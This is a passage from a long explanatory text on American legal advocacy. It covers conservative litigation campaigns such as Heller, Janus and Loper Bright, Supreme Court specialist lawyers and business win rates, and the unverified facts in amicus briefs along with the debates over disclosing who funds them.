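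A sympathetic client can help a campaign even when the case is lost. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a Connecticut city could take the home of the Institute's client, Susette Kelo, for private redevelopment. The decision was so unpopular that more than 40 states changed their laws on taking property, though some of the changes were weak.

Teles, in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), used internal documents and interviews to show that conservatives learned through serious mistakes. Somin, in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* (2009), considers Teles's most important finding to be that voters and interest groups who want legal change also need trained advocates, law firms and receptive judges. The Republican Party's electoral victories alone had not produced these. According to City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*,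 Teles also found that power within the movement shifted from its business backers to people motivated mainly by ideas.

### Did the memorandum start the movement?

Few people outside the Chamber knew about Powell's memorandum until the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson quoted a leaked copy in September 1972. The Chamber then published it in full. According to Washington and Lee University School of Law's *Powell Memorandum*, interest in it revived only in the early 1990s.

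The best evidence of the memorandum's direct influence concerns the Pacific Legal Foundation. A 1993 report by the Alliance for Justice, a liberal group, traced the California chamber's proposal for a nonprofit law firm to the memorandum's circulation within the national Chamber. But Edwin Meese, a former Reagan aide, told the Atlantic Legal Foundation that the Pacific foundation grew out of the fight over Reagan's welfare reforms. Both accounts can be true, since the founders included Reagan's lawyers and the state chamber.

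Mark Schmitt, a liberal policy analyst, accepted this link in The American Prospect (2005) but found few others. Most histories of the conservative movement had not mentioned the memorandum, and he found no evidence that the movement's founders and donors read it after the publicity in 1972. He concluded that many people had started organizations without a master plan, and that some of those organizations failed. In Washington Monthly's *The Myth of the Powell Memo* (2016), he endorsed a narrower account by the historian Jason Stahl, who showed that William Baroody, the head of the American Enterprise Institute, used Powell's argument to raise money for conservative think tanks.

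Southworth gives the memorandum more credit, writing that it circulated widely among business leaders, who then worked with lawyers to establish dozens of legal groups. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2021) went much further, saying that it may have launched a scheme to capture the Supreme Court. The text does not support that claim, because it contains no proposal for choosing justices. Powell also voted with the majority in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision that much of the movement was determined to overturn. The Atlantic's *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* argues that the Horowitz report is a better starting point. That report at least described the kind of lawyers, clients and judges the movement later sought.

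Powell had a more direct effect on doctrine as a justice. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), he wrote the 5–4 decision that let corporations spend money on ballot campaigns. Southworth reports that Powell relied on an argument from the amicus briefs about the interests of listeners. The Chamber, the Pacific Legal Foundation and two other new firms were among those that filed briefs for the bank. *Bellotti* became an important precedent for *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which allowed unlimited corporate spending in elections.

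### How ideas reach a judicial opinion

Judges have to explain their decisions, usually by citing precedent. A judge who wants to depart from precedent needs another source of authority. Scholars can provide one by developing an argument in books and law reviews. A professional network makes the argument familiar to lawyers and future judges, so it seems less eccentric. A law firm then finds a plaintiff whose case raises the argument, and a judge who accepts it can cite the scholarship.

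Hollis-Brusky (2010), in *The Federalist Society and the "Structural Constitution"*, looked for this process in 12 prominent Supreme Court cases on federalism and the separation of powers decided between 1983 and 2001. She identified people active in the Society among the lawyers, amicus filers and judges in each case, then searched the briefs and opinions for the Society's shared ideas, its members' scholarship, and sources favored by originalists, who hold that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when adopted.

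Hollis-Brusky (2013), in *It's the Network*, reports that Federalist Society members were most successful at getting their ideas into Supreme Court opinions when the Court moved furthest from its earlier doctrine. This is consistent with the idea that judges need outside support most when they abandon precedent. But justices who had already decided to change the law would also look for scholarship to cite, so these citations do not show that the scholarship changed any votes. The 12 cases studied were also unusually important, and the network may matter less in routine ones.

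### The campaign behind *Heller*

The Second Amendment protects the right "to keep and bear arms", but it begins by referring to a "well regulated Militia". For most of the 20th century, federal courts held that it did not protect gun ownership unconnected to a militia. Hollis-Brusky traces how the opposing view reached the Supreme Court. In 1994 a group of scholars argued for an individual right in an amicus brief in *United States v. Lopez*, although nobody in that case had raised the Second Amendment. Justice Thomas cited the same scholarship in a 1997 concurrence and suggested that the Court might someday take up the question. Justice Scalia relied on that scholarship in his majority opinion in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008).

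Thomas, Scalia and the scholars who signed the brief all had ties to the Federalist Society. But the individual-right reading of the Second Amendment also had support outside the conservative movement. Sanford Levinson, a liberal law professor, had urged his colleagues in 1989 to take it seriously.

Two lawyers at the Institute for Justice, Clark Neily and Steve Simpson, proposed the lawsuit to Robert Levy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Levy, who did not own a gun, paid for the case himself, and they hired Alan Gura to lead it. A federal appeals court had accepted the individual-right view in 2001, and criminal defendants were starting to use it, so Levy's team wanted law-abiding plaintiffs to reach the Supreme Court first.

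Washington, D.C., was a good place to bring a Second Amendment challenge. It banned nearly all handguns, even at home, so the law would be hard to uphold if a court recognized an individual right to bear arms. The city is also under federal authority, so the justices would not have to decide whether the amendment applies to the states.

The team recruited three men and three women of different ages and races. Shelly Parker said drug dealers had threatened her because she was trying to clean up her neighborhood. Dick Heller carried a handgun as a guard at a federal building but could not keep one at home. The six sued in February 2003. Four years later, the D.C. Circuit ruled that only Heller had standing, because he had applied to register a handgun and the city had refused. If the team had recruited only Parker, the case would have ended there.

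The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's largest gun-rights group, thought the lawsuit was too risky. It filed its own case two months later and asked the court to combine the two, but the judge refused. Southworth cites a 2003 news report on this struggle for control. The NRA also supported a bill in Congress to repeal the handgun ban. Repeal would have given residents what the lawsuit sought but would probably have made the case moot, so Levy opposed the bill.

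The NRA had good reason to be cautious, because in 2003 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was still on the Supreme Court and nobody knew how she would vote. By the time the justices heard the case, Samuel Alito had replaced her, and he voted with the 5–4 majority for an individual right. The lawsuit's slow progress may have helped it win, though Levy's team had not planned that. The NRA's own suit had already failed for lack of standing.

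The District of Columbia contributed to the national precedent in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) by asking the Supreme Court to review its loss. In 2017, after the D.C. Circuit struck down its limits on carrying guns in public, the city did not appeal again because its attorney general, Karl Racine, feared a ruling that would weaken gun laws across the country. This only delayed such a ruling. Five years later, in *Bruen*, the Supreme Court recognized a right to carry guns in public. Gun-rights advocates lost in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), when the justices voted 8–1 to uphold a law that disarms people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

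### Public-sector unions and *Janus*

In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed public-sector unions to charge nonmembers a fee for bargaining on their behalf. The National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, a firm that opposes compulsory union support, challenged such fees in several cases. Justice Alito wrote the majority opinions in two of them, in 2012 and 2014, and his criticism of the 1977 precedent encouraged lawyers to attack it directly.

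The Center for Individual Rights brought the next challenge, for a group of California teachers. It asked the lower courts to rule against its own clients quickly, since only the Supreme Court could overrule the precedent. The justices split 4–4 after Scalia died in 2016, which left the precedent in place.

Another case was already under way in Illinois, where Governor Bruce Rauner had sued over the fees. When the judge found that Rauner had no standing, Mark Janus, a state employee, took over the challenge. Janus paid about $535 a year in fees, far too little to justify bringing a Supreme Court case on his own. The National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation and the Liberty Justice Center, a libertarian firm in Illinois, represented him. The conservative Bradley Foundation had helped finance the wider campaign. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court overruled the 1977 precedent, 5–4.

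Lower courts have kept the ruling fairly narrow. Federal appeals courts have refused to make unions repay fees they had collected in good faith under the old rule. They have also upheld unions' right to bargain on behalf of nonmembers.

### *Loper Bright* and the end of *Chevron* deference

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The decision was a victory for the Reagan administration over an environmental group, and Scalia defended the doctrine for years. Conservatives later turned against it, arguing that it gave agencies power that belonged to judges and legislators. The law professor Philip Hamburger, a prominent critic, founded a law firm, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, in 2017.

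In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the six conservative justices overruled *Chevron* in cases brought by herring-fishing companies. The companies objected to a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, which the government estimated could cost more than $700 a day. Lawyers from the Cause of Action Institute represented one group for free, and Hamburger's firm represented another. Both firms had ties to the network of groups that the billionaire Charles Koch has funded. The government had suspended the monitoring program before the Supreme Court heard the cases, so the companies had little money at stake.

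Agencies can still win cases after *Loper Bright*. The Court left in place earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, and it said Congress may still give an agency discretion. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down federal net-neutrality rules, which would have required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. But two months later, the Supreme Court upheld, 7–2, a federal rule that treats some gun-assembly kits as firearms.

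### Liberal groups and conservative divisions

Liberal and conservative legal groups both raise tax-deductible donations, recruit plaintiffs and plan cases years ahead, and both rely on the First Amendment protection that the NAACP won in *Button*. Liberals founded the American Constitution Society in 2001 as a counterpart to the Federalist Society. For a long time, liberal groups were larger. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Interest Law in the 1990s* reports that conservative groups had fewer than 50 litigators in 1988, and that liberal groups had far more staff and money.

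The biggest difference today is which side has sympathetic judges. Horowitz recognized that liberal lawyers in the 1960s and 1970s had benefited from sympathetic courts as well as their own skill. Conservatives now have the more sympathetic Supreme Court, and Southworth finds that liberal groups have become more defensive. The two sides occasionally cooperate, as in 2024, when the ACLU represented the NRA in a free-speech case against a New York official and won unanimously at the Supreme Court.

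Conservative groups sometimes lose even before a Supreme Court with a conservative majority. In 2025 the Court ruled 6–3 against the advocacy group Consumers' Research, which had argued that Congress gave a federal agency too much power over a fund for telephone and internet service. The same year, the justices split 4–4 over whether Oklahoma could fund a religious charter school, which left in force a state court ruling against the school. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian law firm, represented the state board that had approved the school against Oklahoma's Republican attorney general.

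The movement has always contained groups with different goals. In the Harvard Gazette's *How liberal Law School professors fueled rise of Federalist Society* (2026), Peter Canellos, who wrote a book about Justice Alito, says the Federalist Society grew partly because it welcomed people angry about regulation, abortion or affirmative action. Southworth describes firms competing for donors and for control of precedents. In 1993 evangelical leaders created the Alliance Defense Fund (now Alliance Defending Freedom), partly to reduce such conflict by funding groups that cooperated. The funding gave these leaders more influence over their allies than the marriage groups had, but they could not restrain someone like Levy, who paid for his own case.

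President Trump's tariffs exposed a deeper division in the conservative legal movement. In 2025 the Liberty Justice Center, the New Civil Liberties Alliance and the Pacific Legal Foundation all sued on behalf of businesses, arguing that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. After a trade court ruled against him that May, Trump attacked Leonard Leo and said the Federalist Society had given him bad advice on judges. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the law did not authorize the tariffs, with the six conservative justices evenly split.

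## Specialist advocates and business success at the Supreme Court

All of these campaigns eventually needed the Supreme Court to take a case, and the Court takes very few. A small group of lawyers who practice there regularly has become unusually successful at getting cases heard, and most of them work at firms whose main clients are businesses.

### How the Court chooses its cases

Four of the nine justices must vote to grant a petition for certiorari. The justices mainly look for legal questions that divide the lower courts or matter to the whole country. A petition that argues only that the lower court made a mistake usually fails.

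Most of the justices pool their law clerks, so one clerk reads each petition and writes a memo for all of them. Lazarus (2008) explains in *Advocacy Matters Before and Within the Supreme Court* that these clerks are cautious because recommending a case may embarrass them if a flaw keeps the Court from answering the question, while hardly anyone checks a recommendation to turn a case down. A well-known lawyer's name can reassure the clerk. Justice Scalia told Reuters for its investigation *The Echo Chamber* (Biskupic, Roberts and Shiffman, 2014) that he had voted against borderline petitions when the writing suggested that the lawyer would argue the case badly.

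Companies that won in the lower court also hire specialists to keep the justices from taking the case. A long defense of the lower court's ruling can make the question look important, so specialists concentrate on reasons not to hear the case. They often leave their names off the brief, because a famous advocate's name would suggest that the case matters. Lazarus describes a pension case in which IBM's plan filed its opposition more than two weeks early, apparently so that the justices would act before another appeals court could disagree with the ruling it had won. The justices declined to hear the case.

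### The Solicitor General and the private firms

The Solicitor General's office was the model for these specialists. The Court grants about 70 percent of the office's petitions, compared with less than 4 percent of everyone else's. Rex Lee, Solicitor General under President Reagan, estimated that he refused five out of six agency requests to go to the Supreme Court, to protect his relationship with the justices. The office also replaces arguments it considers weak, even if they succeeded in the lower court. The justices often ask for its advice on whether to hear other people's cases, and in the 2004 term they followed that advice in all 11 cases.

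This trust does not guarantee victory once the Court takes a case. *Who Wins at the Supreme Court?* (Feldman, 2025) reports that the office won fewer than half of the cases it argued under President Obama and in President Trump's first term.

In 1985 Lee joined the law firm Sidley Austin to offer businesses the same kind of expertise. In the 1986 term he argued six cases, and his clients included banks, railroads and mining companies. A rival firm, Mayer Brown, had already hired three senior lawyers from the Solicitor General's office, and other large firms followed.

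Lazarus links this growth partly to changes inside companies. Many had relied on one outside law firm for all their important work, and that firm had no reason to recommend a competitor. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies built larger legal departments, which began to choose a different firm for each kind of case.

Meanwhile, the Court was hearing fewer cases, issuing 153 signed opinions in the 1986 term and 67 in the 2006 term. The specialists still had more work because they wrote more petitions, oppositions and supporting briefs, and took a larger share of the remaining cases.

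### The Chamber of Commerce's litigation center

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opened its National Chamber Litigation Center in 1977, six years after Powell's memorandum. When Lazarus described the center, a board of directors and six committees, each covering a different subject, advised it on strategy. The center sometimes sues, but at the Supreme Court it mostly files amicus briefs that urge the justices to take a case or argue for a particular result.

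Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *How Business Fares in the Supreme Court*, counted 178 of the Chamber's briefs from the 1979 through 2006 terms. In 38 of those cases, no business was a named party, as we would expect if the Chamber cared more about the rule than the parties.

The center also lets companies act together. A specialist preparing a petition looks for outside groups to confirm that the question affects more than one client, and the Chamber can speak for many businesses at once.

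The Chamber's side won 13 of 15 cases in the 2006 term, its best result in 30 years. A few terms later, its side won 13 of 16, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Grants Cert and Rules for Businesses in Growing Percentage*. The Chamber chooses its cases and can favor those it expects to win, so these figures do not measure its influence.

### Do specialists get more cases heard?

Lazarus counted the successful petitions that specialists filed, excluding the Solicitor General's. He defined a specialist as a lawyer who had made at least five Supreme Court arguments or who worked in an office whose lawyers had together made at least ten.

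| Term | Petitions granted | Filed by specialists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 102 | 6 | 6% |
| 2000 | 68 | 17 | 25% |
| 2005 | 67 | 24 | 36% |
| 2006 | 64 | 28 | 44% |
| 2007 (to late January) | 65 | 35 | 54% |

The 2006 figure includes three former Supreme Court clerks who did not meet the definition. Without them, the share is 39 percent, still a large increase since 1980. But the table does not show how many petitions the specialists filed, so the share may have risen because they filed more.

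Biskupic and colleagues examined about 10,300 petitions that private lawyers filed from 2004 through 2012, including those the Court rejected. They identified 66 especially successful lawyers among some 17,000. Those 66 were involved in 43 percent of the cases the Court agreed to hear. The justices accepted 21 percent of their petitions, compared with about 5 percent for private lawyers in general.

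Part of that gap comes from how the reporters chose the 66. They included only lawyers who had filed at least nine petitions and had at least three granted, so a lawyer with exactly nine could qualify only with a success rate of a third or more, whether from skill or luck. Lazarus's figures for two leading firms avoid this problem because he counted all their petitions in four selected terms. The Court granted 32 of the 156 petitions that Sidley Austin and Mayer Brown filed, or about 21 percent, although the 32 include some cases that it sent back to lower courts without a full hearing.

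Specialists also screen cases. One corporate client said it followed the advice of Carter Phillips, Lee's former colleague at Sidley Austin, not to file when he saw no chance of a hearing. A lawyer's high success rate therefore reflects both persuasive petitions and advice against filing weak ones.

Even a small improvement in the chance of a hearing can justify a specialist's fee if a company has a large rule stake. Suppose that overturning a ruling would save the company $10 million in later cases, and that a specialist raised the chance of a hearing from 5 to 21 percent. Petitioners won 67.6 percent of the cases in Feldman's data for the 2000 through 2023 terms. At that rate, the chance of overturning the ruling would rise from about 3 to 14 percent, which is worth about $1.1 million before the cost of arguing the case. Lazarus reported that a petition could easily cost $100,000, so the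 company could roughly break even on the petition if skill accounted for only a tenth of the difference. A one-shotter who had lost $500,000 would gain only about $54,000 from the full difference, and could not justify the fee.

### Do specialists win more votes?

Nelson and Epstein (2022), in *Human Capital in Court*, studied 1,080 cases from the 1980 through 2017 terms to measure the effect of lawyers' experience after the Court has taken a case. The federal government was a party to all of them, so the lawyers on one side were of fairly constant quality. The researchers checked whether the lawyer on the other side had argued at the Supreme Court before, and a third had.

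They then matched experienced lawyers with newcomers based on law school, whether the lawyer had clerked at the Court or worked at a Washington firm, which side had asked for review, and whether the lawyer was arguing for the liberal result. An experienced lawyer was 11 percentage points more likely to win a justice's vote and nearly 14 points more likely to win the case. Having clerked at the Court or worked in Washington made no clear difference, which suggests that connections don't explain the advantage.

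The result for votes was similar with and without matching. The result for winning cases was less certain, because the advantage was not statistically significant in the full set of cases after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

Experienced lawyers might also have had stronger cases. Nelson and Epstein checked 214 cases in which the government's opponent had asked for review. In 21 percent of them, the lawyer who argued the case was not the one who had signed the petition, and these changes were unrelated to the arguing lawyer's experience or to who won. This is evidence against specialists taking over the best cases after the Court has granted them, but specialists could still choose strong cases before filing the petition. The study did not directly measure the strength of each side's legal argument.

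### Why has business been winning more often?

Businesses now win at the Supreme Court more often than they once did. Epstein and Gulati (2022), in *A Century of Business in the Supreme Court, 1920–2020*, found that businesses won 41 percent of the 4,070 argued cases with a business on only one side. Their win rate fell to 29 percent under Chief Justice Warren in the 1950s and 1960s, recovered to 48 percent under Chief Justice Rehnquist, and reached 63 percent under Chief Justice Roberts. It averaged 53 percent in Roberts's first six terms and 71 percent in the next ten, including 83 percent in the 2020 term.

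The long-term rise in businesses' win rate is partly due to their becoming petitioners more often. Petitioners usually have the better chance at the Supreme Court because the justices prefer to take cases in order to reverse them. In the data that Epstein and colleagues collected, businesses were the petitioners in 35 percent of business cases from 1946 to 1968, but in 65 percent from 2005 to 2011. If businesses had kept their earlier win rates as petitioners and respondents, this change alone would have raised their overall win rate from 31 to 37 percent, but the actual rate reached 55 percent. The larger share of business petitioners may itself reflect the justices' sympathy for business, since they decide which petitions to grant.

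Epstein and Gulati tested several other explanations. Republican appointees were about 7 percentage points more likely than Democratic ones to vote for a business. Justices were about 9 percentage points less likely to vote for a business when its opponent was the federal government. In a smaller set of 214 cases against the government, an experienced lawyer raised a business's chance of winning a vote by about 11 percentage points.

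These effects are too small to explain the 15-point rise between the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts. Republican appointees cast a smaller share of the votes under Roberts. The share of cases in which the government opposed business changed little, from 23 to 21 percent. In cases against the government, the share of businesses with an experienced lawyer rose from 36 to 77 percent. If the 11-point effect is real and applies to all business cases, this increase would add about 4.5 points, just under a third of the rise. The true figure could be lower, because individuals suing companies also hired more specialists.

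The justices therefore seem to have become more receptive to business, or the cases changed. Republican appointees voted for business 48 percent of the time under Rehnquist and 63 percent under Roberts, while support among Democratic appointees rose from 44 to 50 percent. The public did not become friendlier to business, as the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in major companies fell from 31 percent in 1973 to 17 percent in 2021. Some justices told Biskupic and colleagues that the Court was getting more patent disputes and more challenges to laws passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

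Win rates also give every case equal weight, regardless of its importance. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a woman who had lost part of her arm sue a drugmaker over its warning label, even though federal regulators had approved it. That decision exposed other drugmakers to similar lawsuits, but it counts as only one defeat. Businesses may also win for reasons that have little to do with sympathy for companies. The businesses that sued over President Trump's tariffs won in February 2026, but the Court based its ruling on the limits of presidential power.

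### Who else gets a specialist?

Specialists also represent people who could not afford to hire them. Feldman found that Seth Waxman, a former Solicitor General in private practice, had won all nine of his criminal-procedure cases since the 2000 term. One was *Hall v. Florida* (2014), in which the Court rejected the state's rigid IQ cutoff for deciding who could be executed. Since the mid-2000s, several law schools have run clinics in which students and experienced lawyers take Supreme Court cases for free. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unsophisticated Clients and the Supreme Court Bar*, a reply to Lazarus, argues that because so many specialists will take a promising case for free, knowing to ask for a specialist matters more than being able to pay.

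Specialist advocates are a good option for a criminal defendant, whose opponent is a government, but they are less helpful to a worker or customer suing a company, because large firms avoid cases against their current or potential clients. Of the 66 leading lawyers that Biskupic and colleagues identified, 51 worked at firms that mainly represented corporate interests. In disputes between companies and individuals, the 66 were three times as likely to file a petition for the company. Some clinics have the same conflicts because they work with lawyers from those firms, and most clinics are small.

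Individuals' lawyers may also have strategic reasons to avoid the Supreme Court. Scott Nelson of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the reporters that he did not want to "go up and make matters worse" by giving a conservative Court the chance to set a bad national precedent. His group put more effort into opposing petitions from businesses.

A company's specialist may not be enough to win when the individual on the other side has one too. In *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn* (2025), a truck driver said he had lost his job after a supposedly THC-free product made him fail a drug test. Lisa Blatt, one of the most experienced Supreme Court advocates, argued for the company that sold it. Easha Anand of Stanford's Supreme Court clinic argued for the driver, and the justices ruled 5–4 that he could seek damages under a federal racketeering law.

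## Amicus briefs and their unverified facts

Lawyers preparing a Supreme Court case also consider what outsiders will tell the justices. A person or organization that is not a party can file an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", brief. The brief may add legal arguments, warn how a ruling would affect an industry, or supply facts missing from the trial record. According to DRI, an organization of civil defense lawyers, since January 2023 an amicus has not needed the parties' consent or the Court's permission to file in the Supreme Court. Private groups still need either consent or permission in the federal courts of appeals.

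The facts in these briefs are usually general claims about the world, such as the claim that violent video games harm children. Lawyers call these legislative facts, to distinguish them from facts that matter only to one case, such as whether a driver ran a red light. A justice can rely on a legislative fact even if no witness testified about it.

At trial, the judge can exclude unreliable expert testimony under *Daubert*, and the other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own. The author of an amicus brief faces no cross-examination. The brief also arrives after the trial record has closed, and the opposing party must answer it within a word limit.

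The number of amicus briefs per Supreme Court case has grown greatly since the 1950s. The law professor Allison Orr Larsen testified to a presidential commission that cases averaged about one brief in the 1950s and five in the 1990s. *Brown* drew six briefs and *Obergefell* 147. Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court* lists 8,263 briefs in 535 cases that the Court had agreed to hear, from the 2017 through 2025 terms, or about 15 per case, not counting the federal government's briefs. Another 7,218 urged the justices to take a case.

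Three-quarters of the filers appear only once, but a few file often. The Cato Institute led 320 briefs, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce 263, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, 172.

### How a lead lawyer organizes the briefs

Many of these groups file at the request of Supreme Court specialists. For *The Amicus Machine*, Larsen and Devins (2016) interviewed 26 such specialists about how they recruit outside supporters and coordinate what those supporters add to a case.

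The lead lawyer first decides which points should come from someone other than the client. In a 2005 case about state bans on shipping wine to out-of-state consumers, the challengers' lawyers recruited one brief on the history of the law and another on how states could protect minors and collect taxes without a ban.

The next step is to find signers. Jeffrey Fisher of Stanford's Supreme Court clinic represented Fane Lozman, a Florida man whose city treated his floating home as a vessel. Fisher wanted to show that floating homes are generally more like houses than boats, which was easier to demonstrate in Seattle and in Sausalito, California. Homeowners' associations there were interested but had no money for a brief. Fisher found a former Supreme Court clerk from Sausalito who would write it for free, and the associations then agreed to sign. Justice Breyer cited the brief in the 2013 opinion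 ruling for Lozman.

In a famous case, the lawyer also has to kethe briefs from repeating one another. More than 150 groups proposed briefs in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a challenge to military trials at Guantánamo Bay. Neal Katyal, who represented the prisoner, spent hundreds of hours talking groups out of filing and ended up with 37 briefs. Parties usually consented in advance to every brief, but Katyal did not, which gave him some control over who could file. With the clerk's permission, he had each group print a short label on the cover of its brief naming the issue the brief addressed. Lawyers lost the power to withhold consent in 2023, but they can still use persuasion and labels.

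Katyal also asked David Remes, a lawyer at another firm, to manage the briefs. A manager who does not represent a party can edit much more freely than a party's lawyer, because the Supreme Court requires an amicus to disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of its brief. Specialists disagree about how much editing counts as writing. One told Larsen and Devins that he would add comments to a draft but not rewrite its sentences.

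Recruiting and coordinating amicus support can be expensive. In a dispute over legal fees after one copyright case, the bill for this work came to more than $531,000. The lawyers who write the briefs often earn little or nothing from them directly, but the work advertises their firms and can attract corporate clients. Between July 2013 and October 2015, 31 leading firms filed 304 amicus briefs, compared with 113 briefs as lead counsel for a party.

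Larsen and Devins defend this system, arguing that specialists have reason to avoid unreliable claims because they have reputations to protect. They add that good briefs help law clerks identify important cases, and that a court that makes rules for the whole country should hear from more than two parties. They concede that the system is clubby and may favor people who can afford the best lawyers. Their argument about reputation is less convincing for factual claims, which the justices rarely have time to check.

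### What supports the facts

Larsen (2014), in *The Trouble with Amicus Facts*, examined every citation to an amicus brief in the Supreme Court's opinions from 2008 to 2013. Of the 606 citations, 124 supported a claim of legislative fact.

| Citations for a factual claim | Number | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in a majority opinion | 75 | 60% |
| Cited only the brief, with no study or other source | 76 | 61% |
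| Concerned a claim that a party had disputed | 35 | 28% |
| Concerned a claim that another amicus had disputed | 33 | 27% |

Larsen judged that 97 of the citations helped answer a question the justice had to resolve. That judgment is subjective, and the strictest of three readers counted 75.

Parties have a good reason not to dispute a doubtful claim in an amicus brief, because a rebuttal uses up part of their limited word count and draws attention to a brief the justices might otherwise have ignored.

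Even when a justice cites only a brief, the brief may cite a good study, so Larsen traced some of the claims to their origins. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), Justice Breyer wrote that American libraries held at least 200 million books published abroad. The number was evidence that a ruling for the publisher could disrupt libraries across the country. It came from the American Library Association's brief, which cited a blog post by an employee of a library cooperative. He wrote that someone had recently asked for an estimate, but he didn't say who. A library cooperative was a sensible place to ask, and the number may be right, but no opposing lawyer could question him about how he had calculated it.

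A repeat player can also pay for research that supports its side. Texaco financed a study of the growth of punitive damages, written by three of its employees and two lawyers from a private firm. The Washington Legal Foundation published the study in November 1992, the month the Supreme Court agreed to review a $10 million punitive award against another oil company. The foundation then cited it in an amicus brief, but the Court upheld the award. Larsen relies on two critics who found that the study covered only states with heavy business litigation, which exaggerated the increase.

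### From brief to opinion

In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), workers argued that the government's background checks violated their privacy. Justice Alito replied for the majority that millions of private employers used similar checks, citing a brief by the Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group. In describing itself, the association had asserted that 88 percent of American companies checked their employees' backgrounds. Larsen found that it gave no source for this figure, so readers of the opinion cannot trace it, and that at least one public survey produced a significantly lower one. Alito could still be right, since millions of employers might run checks even if the true share is lower.

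The best-documented error came from the government, which was a party to the case, not an amicus. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court considered when judges should postpone a deportation while an immigrant appeals. The Solicitor General's office wrongly told the justices that the government had a "policy and practice" of helping deported immigrants return if they won their appeals. Chief Justice Roberts relied on this assurance when he held that deportation does not automatically cause irreparable harm.

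The statement surprised immigration lawyers because some of their clients had won and still could not come back. They filed a Freedom of Information Act request to find out what it was based on, and a judge ordered the government to release internal emails. The Solicitor General's office then wrote to the Supreme Court to admit that no such uniform practice existed, but lower courts had already changed how they decided requests to postpone deportation. The lawyers found the error only because they had clients who knew the statement was false and could sue for the records. A doubtful statistic in an amicus brief may have no opponents with the knowledge and means to challenge it.

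A citation can also help a political campaign. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), which upheld a federal ban on one abortion method, Justice Kennedy wrote that some women come to regret their abortions and that severe depression can follow. He acknowledged finding no reliable data, but cited an amicus brief that relied on David Reardon, an anti-abortion researcher whose conclusions the American Psychological Association rejected. The brief also included statements from 180 women, gathered by the group Operation Outcry, which announced on its website after the decision that "the Supreme Court is listening!" The statements were evidence that some women felt regret, but could not show how often abortion caused depression.

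### Do the briefs change decisions?

Researchers have usually tested the influence of amicus briefs by comparing how often parties win with and without them. Like the Chamber of Commerce's win rate, this comparison may partly reflect which cases outside groups chose to join. A party with a good case may also have lawyers who are better at recruiting support. A study by the political scientist Paul Collins, which Larsen cites, found only a marginal benefit.

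Collins and two colleagues later used plagiarism-detection software to compare amicus briefs with the Court's majority opinions. They found that the justices regularly adopted language from the briefs, particularly from the Solicitor General's and from clearly written ones. This is good evidence that the justices or their clerks use the briefs, but weaker evidence that the briefs change votes, because a justice who has already decided may borrow wording that supports the decision. Counting citations to the briefs can understate their influence, because a brief can persuade a justice who never mentions it. Larsen and Devins acknowledged on SCOTUSblog that nobody can say for sure whether amicus briefs change outcomes.

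Facts in amicus briefs can matter even if they change no votes, because lower courts may rely on them later. In a 1990 abortion case, the American Psychological Association filed a brief on the maturity of teenagers. Justice Scalia cited it in his 2005 dissent from a ruling that ended the death penalty for juveniles. Wisconsin's highest court then cited Scalia's reference when it upheld a juvenile's punishment.

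### Who pays for the briefs?

Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires a group filing an amicus brief in a federal court of appeals to disclose whether a party or its lawyers wrote or paid for the brief. The group must also name anyone else who gave money for it, except the group's own members and lawyers. The Supreme Court has a similar rule.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Hank Johnson have campaigned for broader disclosure because a few donors can finance many seemingly separate groups. Suppose a foundation gives ten groups $200,000 a year each for general expenses, and all ten file briefs on the same side. None of them has to mention the foundation, so the judges may think they are hearing ten independent views.

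In *It's a Trap! A (Likely Unconstitutional) Solution in Search of a Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Lucas (2025) reply that judges should decide cases on their merits, whoever is involved. But lawyers recruit respected signers because they think names matter, and the Supreme Court's clerk has explained that disclosure helps the justices judge a brief's credibility.

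The privacy argument is stronger. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because exposure could frighten people out of joining. Supporters of an unpopular cause may still face threats or lose their jobs if their names become public.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules spent nearly six years revising Rule 29. According to *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025), it received more than 400 comment letters, and lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants objected. One proposal would have required every private group to ask the court's permission to file an amicus brief. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2024) called this unnecessary and inefficient, and the committee dropped it. In April 2025 the committee also rejected a rule that would have required disclosure when a party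 or its lawyers supplied at least 25 percent of a group's annual revenue, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judicial Panel Drops Donor Disclosure Provision in Amicus Brief Disclosure Rule*.

The version that went to the Supreme Court in September 2025 treated new members like outsiders, so a group would have had to name anyone who had joined within the past year and given more than $100 for the brief. The aim was to stop people from joining a group just to fund a brief anonymously. After leaders of the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body, raised privacy concerns, the rulemaking committees withdrew the package in March 2026. It had been due to take effect that December.

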